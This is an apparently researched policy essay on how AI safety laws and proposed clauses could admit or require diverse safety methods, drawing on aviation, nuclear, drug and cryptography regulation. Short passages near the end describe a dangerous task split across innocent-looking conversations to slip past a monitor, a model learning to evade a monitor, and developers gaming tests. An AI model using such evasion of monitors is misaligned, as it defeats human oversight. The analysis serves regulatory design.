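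California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework.

The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets and assesses capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents and manages the risk from its internal use of models. The law doesn't specify any alignment technique or test. It defines a catastrophic risk roughly as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't set a maximum probability for such an incident, so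 the company decides how much risk to accept.

One item on the list could narrow the choice of methods, because it requires the company to describe how it incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The company can explain that it departs from them, but copying them is simpler. The EU's glossary for the Code at least calls for something beyond what companies already do.

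If a company breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes voluntary promises binding, but it also discourages precise ones. Suppose one developer promises that its agents will take destructive actions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, and another promises only to test them appropriately. A court could measure whether the first had broken its promise, but a violation by the second would be hard to prove unless it had done almost no testing. A cautious lawyer will therefore advise vague wording.

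The law partly addresses this by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how well the company is following the framework. A developer can still lower its standard, but it must do so publicly, which lets critics and journalists compare the old and new versions, as they have done with Anthropic's.

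Companies have also separated their legal promises from their voluntary ones. Anthropic addresses SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for the law and kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider practices, including some that go beyond the law. The duty to comply applies most clearly to the document a company writes for the law, so the most ambitious promises may remain voluntary.

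New York's RAISE Act was stronger when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It would have set a general duty based on results, forbidding large developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", whatever their own protocols allowed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended law requires large developers to publish and follow frameworks, as California's does. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and generally gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

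The amendment made compliance more predictable but removed the only part of the law that could have stopped a company with a weak framework. The original duty named no method, so it would not obviously have reduced the variety of safety methods, although a familiar method might have seemed safer to a developer defending its decision in court. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the laws in all three states mainly cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

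### The federal proposals

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the first version of the FRONTIER Act, which appeared in July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The bill was meant to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones.

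*The strongest AI bills yet*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three main proposals that existed by December. One is a revised FRONTIER Act from Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Anthropic's chief executive set out a fourth plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

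| Proposal | Main requirement | Who decides whether a model is safe enough |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Mainly the developer, unless the government blocks the model |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before the release of an advanced model | The regulator |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | The regulator beforehand, and courts after an accident |
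| Amodei's outline | Risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and a delay before a much stronger model helps build the next | The developer and outside evaluators, unless the government blocks risky training |

These requirements concern who examines a model and when a company may go ahead, so they leave the safety method to the developer, but their indirect effects would differ a lot. In the decision model, an approval rule like the MONITOR Act's raises both the chance of refusal and the loss from it, because the company cannot earn anything from its AI model while the regulator decides. A developer with an unusual method would face the greatest risk. But an approval rule can also stop a company that has set itself an easy standard, which SB 53 cannot do.

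Liability under the SAFE AI Act would leave developers freer to choose their safety methods. They would pay for their models' unintended actions against third parties, whatever method they had used to prevent them, so a better method would save them money even if no assessor recognised it. Liability rules work badly for the worst accidents, but the draft's limits on capability growth would help with those. The limits would also give slower methods, such as designs that aim at provable guarantees, more time to catch up. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and several generations of models would come out in that time.

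Amodei's delay would last perhaps 60 to 90 days. It treats every safety method alike and would give evaluators time to understand unfamiliar evidence. A company racing to the next model is unlikely to offer that time voluntarily. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg*. The charge deserves some weight, because compulsory risk reports and outside reviews would burden a newcomer more than a company that already pays for them. A size threshold, like the one in SB 53, partly solves that problem.

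### A common test written by the companies

Developers may agree on shared rules before Congress does. OpenAI has said it will work with other frontier companies on voluntary standards, with or without government support. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposed series of limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before continuing. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not specified the pass mark or how developers should reach it.

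A common rule would answer the argument that a company can't be careful unless its competitors are too. Choosing monitoring as the first check is more worrying for the variety of safety methods. Monitoring is valuable, but a model that is easy to monitor can still do harm. A developer that had removed dangerous knowledge from its model, or built a system without goals of its own, might get no credit for it. A pass mark that depended on reading a model's written reasoning would also expose every company to the same failure, as would an AI Office rule requiring readable reasoning. A check that measured how likely a developer is to catch or prevent a harmful action would let those other methods count.

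## Writing a clause that admits other methods

A drafter who wants a prescriptive clause to admit other methods can borrow from regulators who have already made this change. Rules for buildings, aircraft, reactors and drugs used to name the material, design or test a company had to use, and all of them now allow alternatives. The applicant nearly always has to prove that its method is good enough. The rules differ in who judges the proof, how long a decision takes and what happens to the old method afterwards.

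### A local official decides

Most American states and cities base their building law on the International Building Code, a model code from the International Code Council (ICC). The code has many specific requirements and one clause that lets a builder depart from them. SBC Industry's *Alternative materials* reproduces the clause's 2015 wording, which allows any unlisted design or method that the local building official has approved. The official must approve an alternative if it is satisfactory, complies with the code's intent and is "not less than the equivalent" of what the code prescribes.

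A local version of the clause on eCode360 requires the alternative to be equivalent in quality, strength, effectiveness, fire resistance, durability and safety. A wall that is twice as strong but slightly less durable could therefore fail. The official can demand tests at no expense to the local government, and must give written reasons for a refusal.

Small changes in wording affect how strong a claim to approval the builder has. Under the model code, an equivalent alternative "shall be approved". Under Washington State's energy code, the official "shall have the authority to approve" one (Washington Administrative Code, *Alternative materials, design and methods of construction and equipment*). A builder with good evidence can claim approval under the model code, but the official in Washington seems to have more room to refuse.

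Nobody keeps a national count of these approvals, because thousands of local offices grant them separately. But builders have used them for some very large buildings. Colorado Code Consulting's *Assessment of Alternate Materials and Methods of Construction* (2013) notes that shopping malls were an alternative design until 1982. The first fully enclosed American mall had opened in 1956, so builders relied on special approval for about 25 years before the codes covered malls.

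The route's weakness is that a builder may have to argue the same case again in the next town. An ICC subsidiary reduces this repetition by publishing product evaluation reports that local officials can rely on. Manufacturers must renew these reports periodically. A small office may also lack the expertise to judge an unusual design. A proposal in ICC (2022) to rewrite the chapter on officials' powers therefore defined "peer review" as an independent technical review by an approved third party.

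### An accepted list for small aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, used to set detailed design rules for small airplanes in Part 23 of its regulations. A manufacturer whose design the rules did not cover needed an exemption, a special condition or a finding that the design was equally safe, all of which took time and had uncertain outcomes. The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) reports that an advisory committee of manufacturers, trade associations and foreign regulators found that the industry generally believed a company could reduce the business risk of certifying an airplane only by avoiding novel designs and test methods.

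The FAA's rewrite, which covers airplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and a maximum weight of 19,000 pounds, replaced most of the detail with required results. The detail moved into standards written by a committee of ASTM, a private standards body. The FAA reviews each standard, changes it where necessary and publishes a list of those it accepts. An applicant can follow the accepted standards or propose its own means of compliance, which also needs the FAA's acceptance.

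The reform took nine years, from the first study in 2008 until the rule took effect in August 2017. The first list of means of compliance followed in 2018. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, it contained 63 means based on 30 standards, and the FAA had accepted 46 of the 63 as published. The FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2020) records that the agency had reviewed 35 standards covering 65 sections of the rules by that year.

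The latest list, FAA's *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026), took effect on 18 November. A footnote states that the accepted means are for traditional airplanes, and that novel designs require evaluation and possibly changes to those means. For electric propulsion, an FAA division will decide the criteria and the acceptable ways to meet them. Companies with unusual airplanes still have to negotiate, without the quicker path now available for ordinary ones.

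The list also makes some advice stricter. In a guide to analysing electrical loads, the FAA replaced "should" with "must" throughout, so anyone who chooses the guide has to follow all of it. The agency also gives no credit under its stall rule for systems that arrest an airplane's descent, such as a whole-aircraft parachute. This is defensible, because the rule is about keeping control of the airplane and a parachute only helps after the pilot has lost control. But a manufacturer that invested in parachutes would still have to meet the stall rule in some other way.

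The lists do not show how many applicants propose their own means of compliance or how many succeed. A regulator would have to publish both numbers to know whether its route works.

### Proof in place of tests in aircraft software

Aircraft software normally follows DO-178, a document from the aviation standards body RTCA. It sets objectives, describes activities that would meet them and lists the evidence to produce. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls the current edition, DO-178C, an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one. DO-178C also has a section on alternative methods.

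The FAA's *Alternatives to RTCA/DO-178B for Software in Airborne Systems and Equipment* (2011) sets out the procedure for the previous edition. The applicant describes the intent of each objective it wants to meet differently and shows that its approach gives the same level of assurance. It should get the FAA's agreement before starting the work. The FAA normally writes an "issue paper" that records the proposal, the agency's position and how they resolved their disagreements. At the end, the applicant has to show that it followed the plan. The procedure sets no deadline for the FAA, and the paper warns that a late proposal may delay the project and that other countries' authorities may refuse what the FAA accepts.

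Airbus used this kind of route to replace some tests with mathematical proof. Moy and Ledinot (2013) describe the process in *Testing or Formal Verification*. An engineer specifies exactly what each small piece of a program must do by writing conditions that must hold before and after it runs. A tool then tries to prove that the code, which is produced in a separate step, meets these conditions for every possible input, whereas a test would try only some. Engineers must also check that the compiler preserves the proved properties when it turns the code into machine instructions.

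DO-178B made it harder for Airbus to use proofs because some of its objectives referred specifically to tests. The standard also required developers to measure how much of the code their tests had exercised, which has no meaning for a proof. Airbus had to treat its proofs as an alternative method and work with the authorities to get them approved.

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, removed the obstacle by starting from the purpose of the measurement, which is to reveal missing tests, missing requirements and code that serves no requirement. It lists four other activities that achieve the same purpose when a developer uses proof. In one, the developer must justify every assumption behind the proof, such as the range of values a sensor can send.

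Airbus had begun moving these tools from research to its software teams in 2001, and DO-333 came out in December 2011. The supplement alone took about five years, according to *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011). Experience on real aircraft, including the A380, probably helped, because the committee could see how the method worked in practice. Even then, NASA expected companies and officials to need more guidance and commissioned worked examples, which it published as *DO-333 Case Studies*.

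This route has admitted other methods for parts of the process more than for the whole. *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations* (Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues, 2016), a study for the FAA, looked for a complete alternative to DO-178B and found none. But it found that proof had saved money for Airbus and the aircraft maker Dassault, mainly because engineers who change a program can rerun the proof instead of rewriting tests.

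### Replacing a prescribed reactor calculation

If a large pipe breaks in a nuclear reactor, the cooling water escapes and the fuel heats up. Emergency pumps have to flood the core before the metal tubes around the fuel, called cladding, become brittle and break. US rules limit the cladding's temperature to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) and its oxidation to 17% of its thickness. Operators can't test whether a working reactor would stay within these limits by breaking one of its pipes, so they have to calculate what would happen.

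From 1974 the rules also prescribed how to calculate it. Appendix K to the regulations listed required and acceptable features of the model, many of them deliberately pessimistic because engineers understood such accidents poorly. Years of experiments then showed that real temperatures would be much lower than the model calculated. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explained in the Federal Register (1988) that this pessimism restricted the operation of some reactors and could lead to worse designs and operating procedures for the cooling systems.

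According to an NRC staff paper, the staff considered allowing realistic models but lowering the limits to compensate. The Commission instead kept the limits and required anyone using a realistic model to estimate its uncertainty and show a high probability of staying within them. It considered the 95th percentile good enough. In a hypothetical case, the old method might give 2,150°F for a plant, which is 50°F below the limit. A realistic model might give 1,500°F as its best estimate and 1,800°F at the 95th percentile, which would raise the margin to 400°F without any change to the plant. The operator might then be able to run it at higher power.

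An engineer can make the estimate with only 59 runs of the model, using randomly drawn inputs. The chance that all 59 results fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The highest result is therefore a safe upper estimate of that percentile with 95% confidence, provided that the model and the ranges of its inputs are sound.

The operator must prove that other methods are acceptable, and the NRC decides whether it has. To prepare for this, the NRC developed its own method of estimating uncertainty, partly to audit what companies submitted. It had learned from twenty years of experience that the best way to review a company's method was to do an independent analysis with a different one. Companies did not have to use the NRC's method.

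The new rule came 14 years after Appendix K. Experiments provided the knowledge needed for the change, and operators had a financial reason to want it. An interim step in 1983 also helped. According to NRC's *Statistical Methods ECCS Analysis*, the staff told the Commission that they would let companies use statistical analysis to relax every pessimistic assumption that Appendix K did not strictly require.

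Of the 21 commenters who addressed whether the NRC should keep allowing the old calculation, 17 wanted it allowed indefinitely, and the agency agreed because the method erred on the safe side. In 2000, twelve years after the change, the NRC reported that most evaluations still used Appendix K, which was still in the regulations in August 2026. The decision model for leaving a safe harbour would predict this, since an operator that didn't need more margin had nothing to gain from a new analysis. Keeping the old method did no harm to safety, but its continued use means that a drafter should not expect a new route to change an industry's habits quickly.

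### Replacing animal tests of drugs

American drug law long required companies to submit preclinical tests, "including tests on animals", before they tried a drug on people. Congress removed those words in December 2022 with the FDA Modernization Act 2.0. The law now requires "nonclinical tests" and lists examples including cell tests, computer models, animal tests and organ chips, which are small devices that grow human cells in conditions like those in the body. Companies can still use animals, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still decides whether their evidence is good enough.

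The new wording made other methods legal but did not specify which ones the FDA would accept. In April 2025 the agency published a roadmap that aims to make animal studies the exception within three to five years. It starts with monoclonal antibodies, drugs that bind so specifically to human targets that animals can be a poor guide to their effects. In December 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance that would let companies shorten or skip the usual six-month monkey studies for many antibodies with a single target. That month the Senate passed a further bill that would require the FDA to remove outdated references to animal tests from its regulations, three years after Congress had removed them from the statute.

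Organ chips show that a method can be permitted well before it is validated. In 2022 the company Emulate reported that its liver chip had detected 87% of a set of drugs that harmed patients' livers after passing animal tests, with no false alarms. The study used 27 drugs, too few to show how well the chip would perform on new kinds of drug. In September 2024 the FDA admitted the chip to a pilot programme for new methods. Admission began a formal evaluation of the chip but did not complete it.

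A European case shows how one test method replaced another, from start to finish. Manufacturers used to inject samples of some medicines into rabbits and watch for fever, a sign of contamination. In 1995 researchers described a test that uses human blood cells instead. A European validation centre endorsed tests of this kind in 2006, and the European Pharmacopoeia, the official book of quality standards for medicines, included one in 2010, but the rabbit test remained acceptable. In 2021 the body responsible for the Pharmacopoeia announced that it would phase out the rabbit test in about five years, and it removed the last requirements for it in July 2025.

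Validation succeeded largely because laboratories could test the new method on blind samples containing known amounts of the contaminant. If they had only compared its results with those of the rabbit test, every error in the rabbit test would have counted against the better method. AI researchers can similarly train a flaw into a model and check which methods find it, though a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one.

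### Setting the terms

A clause that requires a new method to be "at least as safe" as the listed one needs to allow a margin. Suppose both methods let through 2% of attacks. Without a margin, developers who have to show with 95% confidence that the new method is no worse will succeed only about 5% of the time, however many trials they run. If the new method may be up to one percentage point worse, about 3,400 trials of each method give it a 90% chance of passing. Halving the margin quadruples the number of trials needed.

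Margins can also accumulate. If each applicant compares its method with the one approved most recently, five approvals could take the rate from 2% to 7% without anyone breaking the rule. The NRC avoided this by comparing every calculation with the same fixed limits, and a drafter who can state the required result should also require comparison with a fixed limit.

Where no number is available, the applicant has to argue that it meets the purpose of the old requirement, and someone has to write that purpose down. Aviation regulators have tried to do this for software in general. EASA and FAA's *SW&AEH Task Force "Abstraction Layer" Report #3* (2024) describes twenty criteria for judging whether another industry's standard is good enough for aircraft. Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding* describes the work of another group, which reduced the aims to three. The written specification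 must capture what people want, the system must meet the specification, and nothing else in the system may do unacceptable harm. The group also tried to write criteria for checking these properties, but abandoned that approach when case studies in 2018 exposed its deficiencies. A short statement of purpose is flexible, but it leaves most of the work to the assessor.

For that reason, the choice of assessor matters as much as the wording. EASA and the FAA plan to have public working groups assess whole standards against the twenty criteria. They do not plan to let officials apply the criteria in individual certification projects, because different officials might reach different conclusions. For AI, a single national panel would be more consistent than a set of private auditors, and more likely to have seen an unusual method before.

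A deadline is useful only if the clause specifies what happens when the assessor misses it. Under American drug law, a company may start human trials 30 days after it files its application unless the FDA stops it. That works because the FDA has the staff to read applications in time. With a weaker regulator, automatic approval would let dangerous products through, while automatic refusal would let the regulator block a method by doing nothing. A compromise is to let the developer launch while it waits for a decision, provided it uses a listed safeguard alongside its own. Running both costs more, but the developer doesn't lose sales during the wait.

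Publishing approvals saves the next applicant from proving the same thing again. It also lets competitors use evidence that the first company paid for, so a company might prefer to wait for someone else to apply. A public fund can reduce this problem by paying to validate the method in general, while each developer pays to test its own product. This also helps small companies, which can least afford to validate a whole method.

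Expiry dates keep the list current. The ICC revises its codes every three years, and the FAA reissues its list for small airplanes as ASTM revises the standards. Expiry dates should apply to listed methods as well as alternatives. Otherwise a new method needs repeated renewal while an old one, like Appendix K, stays on the list indefinitely.

Sometimes an event is a better trigger than a date. Research done after the NRC wrote Appendix K showed that one of its formulas could give overly optimistic results. In 1988 the agency removed the formula from the list but let operators keep it in already approved models, because those models were pessimistic overall. An operator lost this permission if it changed its model in a way that lowered the calculated temperature by 50°F or more. Operators also had to report errors within 30 days if the sizes of the resulting temperature changes added up to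 more than 50°F. Two 40°F errors in opposite directions had to be reported even though they cancelled out, because large errors in either direction cast doubt on the model.

### An illustrative AI clause

The following prescriptive clause is invented, though its parts resemble real ones:

> Before release, the developer shall train the model with human feedback and show that it refuses at least 95% of the questions in Test Set A.

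It requires a specific technique and a specific test, presumably to keep the model from helping people do serious harm. Here is an illustrative rewrite for a single hazard. Its numbers are placeholders that a regulator would have to justify.

1. *Result.* With all its safeguards in place, the service must give useful help towards making a chemical or biological weapon in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts, for each type of attack on the regulator's current list. The developer must show this with 95% confidence.
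2. *Accepted methods.* The developer may train the model to refuse, filter requests and answers, remove dangerous material from the training data, or combine these. For these methods, the standard attack test is sufficient evidence.
3. *Equivalence route.* The developer may use any other method, or offer other evidence, if it shows that the service achieves the result in paragraph 1 with the same confidence. The panel may add attacks aimed at the new method's own weak points.
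4. *Decision.* An expert panel must decide within 45 days of receiving a complete application, and must give written reasons. Until it decides, the developer may release the service only with an accepted method also in place and after passing the standard test.
5. *Publication and cost.* The panel must publish each decision with its conditions and a summary of the evidence, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The developer pays to test its own service. The regulator pays to validate methods for general use.
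6. *Expiry.* Every entry in paragraph 2 and every approval under paragraph 3 lapses after 18 months unless the panel renews it on current evidence. The developer must report within ten days any errors that together change its estimated failure rate by more than a quarter, counting increases and decreases alike.

Paragraph 1 applies to the service that people use, so a developer gets full credit for a strong filter. If no attempt succeeds, the developer needs about 3,000 independent attempts for each type of attack, or about 30,000 for a list of ten types.

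An unlisted method needs a panel even if it can pass the same test as the listed ones, because the standard attacks come from experience with known methods and may miss a new method's weaknesses. For example, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity might catch every standard attack but miss a dangerous task spread across many innocent-looking conversations. The panel's main job is to think of such attacks. Paragraph 3 also admits other kinds of evidence, so a developer with a mathematical guarantee could submit the proof and its assumptions, as Airbus did.

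This clause is slower and stricter than the EU Code, which lets a developer substitute its own security measures and explain them afterwards. That seems reasonable for weapons, where a single failure could do great harm. For a milder hazard, such as rude answers, a drafter could drop the panel and rely on a report after release.

### Where the clause could be abused

| Abuse | Possible defence |
|---|---|
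| A developer insists that borderline answers are not "useful help" | Outside experts grade the answers without knowing which method produced them |
| A developer repeats the test until it passes | The developer registers each test in advance and reports every result |
| A developer tests a guarded service, then publishes the model's weights | The regulator treats published weights as a separate service, which anyone can run without the guards |
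| The panel keeps adding attacks until the applicant gives up | The panel must name all its attacks within 15 days |
| Large developers lobby to keep their own methods on the list | Renewal depends on current evidence, which the panel publishes |

Repeated testing is the easiest of these to underestimate. A service that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 should not pass, and it has only about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 attempts without a failure. If its developer secretly runs the whole test 20 times, the chance of at least one clean run is about 64%. The developer could then submit a clean run and discard the others.

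The list of attack types is another weak point, because both the standard test and the 1-in-1,000 limit depend on it. If the regulator doesn't keep the list current, developers will train against the old attacks, and a service could pass while still being easy to break with new ones. Outsiders who find new attacks should be able to propose them for the list, and the regulator should be able to add urgent ones without waiting for the next revision.

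The regulator could also undermine the clause by underfunding the panel. A panel with three members and forty applications would struggle to meet a 45-day deadline. Charging applicants the full cost would make only the companies that try something different pay for the panel. A levy on all developers, including those that use accepted methods, would fund it without making unusual methods more expensive.

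## Requiring more than one method

Equivalence routes are optional, and most reactor operators kept the old cooling calculation after the NRC allowed others. A regulator that wants more than one method in use can require it. American nuclear rules have required different kinds of systems within a single plant since 1971. NIST standardises encryption methods that rest on different mathematics, but doesn't require anyone to use two at once.

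### Unlike systems in one reactor

A nuclear plant has several copies of the equipment that shuts the reactor down in an emergency. The copies protect the plant if one breaks, but not if a shared design flaw makes them all fail, which nuclear engineers call a common-cause failure.

The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the agency's reviewers, quotes two of the design criteria that deal with using more than one method. The first criterion requires two independent systems "of different design principles" for controlling the nuclear reaction. One system must use control rods, and the plant's designer chooses the other. The second criterion requires designers to use diversity "to the extent practical" in the system that protects the reactor.

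Computers made the problem more urgent. In older analogue equipment, a shared failure usually came from a slow process such as corrosion, so staff had time to notice it. Identical copies of a program contain the same mistakes and can all fail at the same moment. In 1993 the NRC told applicants to assume that such a failure happens during each accident they analyse. If it could disable a safety function, they had to provide a diverse backup. The backup could do a different job from the failed system, or consist of operators acting by hand if they had enough time.

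### What counts as different

Preckshot's 1994 report for the NRC, *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, describes six kinds of diversity and ranks the differences within each kind by how much they help.

| Kind of diversity | Most effective difference |
|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies, such as analogue and digital |
| Equipment | Different manufacturers with fundamentally different designs |
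| Functional | Different physical mechanisms, such as inserting rods and adding boron |
| Human | Different companies doing the design |
| Signal | Different measurements sensed by different physical effects, such as pressure and neutron flux |
| Software | Different algorithms, logic and program structure |

A difference in design matters more than a difference in supplier. Preckshot ranked two fundamentally different designs from one manufacturer above the same design from two manufacturers. Separate manufacturers may use the same chips, and in extreme cases two suppliers sell the same circuit board under different labels. Preckshot ranked writing the software in another programming language last in its category.

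An analogue backup to a digital system is clearly diverse. Two digital systems need several differences to count as diverse, and the applicant has to argue that the combination is enough. The two systems must also be independent, so NRC reviewers check whether they share a power supply, memory, communications, or a maintenance tool that could damage both.

*Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (Wood, Belles and colleagues, 2010) sets out strategies for choosing enough diversity. It includes a method for scoring diversity, but the NRC warns that nobody has benchmarked the score and that applicants should not rely on it alone. Preckshot also warned that diversity is not the same as quality, since a company new to nuclear work may bring both a fresh approach and many basic errors.

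### Earning an exemption from diversity

By 2022 the NRC's staff thought the requirement for a backup was too rigid. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022) asked the commissioners to let applicants argue that a shared failure would add little risk, or that other measures dealt with it well enough. The commissioners approved the proposal, with some edits, in May 2023.

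The staff did not trust anyone's estimate of how often software fails in this way. An applicant can avoid the estimate by assuming that the failure is certain and calculating how much more dangerous the plant becomes. Reviewers treat the failure as insignificant if it adds less than one in a million to the yearly chance of core damage and less than one in ten million to the yearly chance of a large early release of radioactivity. NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* still requires a diverse backup if the failure is significant and the applicant cannot show that other measures are adequate.

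An applicant can also rule out a shared failure through testing, but only by trying every possible combination and sequence of inputs. This is feasible for a simple controller but not for a language model.

The policy requires control-room displays and manual controls that are unlikely to fail along with the computer. The industry's trade association wanted to apply risk arguments to this requirement too. The staff considered this impractical, but the commissioners let applicants propose an alternative if the plant is equally safe.

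Under the revised policy, the applicant has to justify doing without a second method, which reverses the burden of an equivalence route. An AI rule could work the same way. A developer would test its model with a safeguard switched off, or test a version not trained to refuse. If even that version gives no useful help with a weapon, a second safeguard against weapons would waste money. The comparison is weaker for agents, because AI developers have nothing as good as nuclear engineers' detailed models of what happens when a system fails.

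### A backup built on other mathematics

A large quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use, so NIST has been choosing replacements. The main replacement for general encryption, ML-KEM, relies on certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, being hard to solve. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. In March 2025 NIST chose a backup, HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes instead. CyberInsider quotes Dustin Moody, who leads the project, as saying that organisations should keep moving to the standards finished in 2024 and that HQC is there in case ML-KEM proves vulnerable.

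NIST made a similar choice for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The main scheme uses lattices, and the backup, SLH-DSA, uses hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is hard to reverse. SLH-DSA is larger and slower, according to SecurityWeek, so few people would choose it if they were sure the main scheme would stay secure.

In this portfolio, HQC is a backup that protects only messages sent after people switch to it. Anyone who broke ML-KEM could still read messages they had recorded before the switch. Encrypting each message with both methods would protect those messages too, but it takes more computation and bandwidth.

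### What HAWK tested

NIST has also been looking for additional signature schemes. NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) lists nine that reached the third round in May. Four of them (UOV, QR-UOV, MAYO and SNOVA) are versions of one basic design, so the group was less varied than nine separate designs would be. HAWK was the only one based on lattices (Dao, 2026, *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*).

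In July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised the work was not an expert in lattice cryptography. Mathematicians already knew that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would help an attacker, but they did not know whether anyone could find one until the model did. The attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸.

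Larger versions remain impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security, which would remove much of its appeal. Its designers, who included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch mathematics institute CWI (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026), confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July (The Hacker News, 2026).

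The case supports the argument for having a backup, because HAWK had survived two years of expert review before the attack. It does not show whether a backup works, because nobody had deployed HAWK and so nobody had to switch. The attack does not work on other lattice schemes, so it is no evidence that ML-KEM will fail or that HQC would survive if ML-KEM failed.

The same AI model can examine every scheme in a portfolio, which should worry anyone who relies on one, and Anthropic has begun to audit other schemes. Flaws in schemes based on unrelated mathematics could therefore be found within months of each other, before users have finished switching. Unusual mathematics doesn't guarantee safety either. SIKE, an earlier candidate that used neither lattices nor codes, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop.

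### Twenty-seven programs

A second method adds little if it fails in the same cases as the first. The best-known measurement of this comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the majority answer is used. Some supporters argued that each program could then be less reliable than a single program would need to be, and one suggested buying programs by mail order from hobbyists.

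Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested the assumption behind this, that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a program they trusted.

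Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently, this would have happened about 126 times. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some mistakes had the same cause. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line at an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Other programs had different mistakes but failed on the same inputs, because some inputs were harder to handle.

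A later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, gives failure rates that show how much the extra programs helped. A single program failed on average in 0.07% of tests, or 700 in a million, while three programs voting failed in about 40 in a million. If three equally reliable programs failed independently, at least two would fail on the same test with a probability of about 3 × 0.0007², or 1.5 in a million. Voting therefore cut failures by a factor of about 17, compared with nearly 500 if the programs had failed independently.

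Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the technique at UCLA, and several of his former students objected. They argued that the student programmers had worked casually and tested too little, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the shared faults. They also cited their own experiment, where identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA group had counted faults without testing whether failures were independent, and that their own programs failed less often than the programs in UCLA experiments with published failure rates.

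The reply is convincing on independence, partly because a NASA-led team that included one of the critics reached the same conclusion with 20 other programs. That experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also gives supporters of the technique some evidence, because voting among three programs cut the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%. Knight and Leveson warned that their own result came from one small program and might not apply to others, and they never claimed that the technique was useless. Cai, Lyu and Vouk still described the correlation of faults as a matter of debate in their 2005 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

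The idea has returned because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Versions written by the same language model may well share more mistakes than the students' versions did.

### Two unlike safeguards in one company

A standard could require each AI developer to have two different kinds of safeguard against a serious hazard. China's standard for generative AI already comes close, because it sets separate requirements for screening what users type and for the model's unfiltered answers.

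Preckshot's categories suggest which methods should count as different. Human feedback and AI feedback would be a weak pair, because both shape the same network by rewarding answers that look good. Two filters from different suppliers would also be a weak pair if both were built on the same language model. Removing dangerous material from the training data and filtering the answers would be a better pair, because the first limits what the model learns and the second limits what reaches the user. For an agent, a monitor that reads the network's internal activity could work alongside strict limits on which files and accounts the agent can access. Those limits would still hold if the model had learned to evade the monitor.

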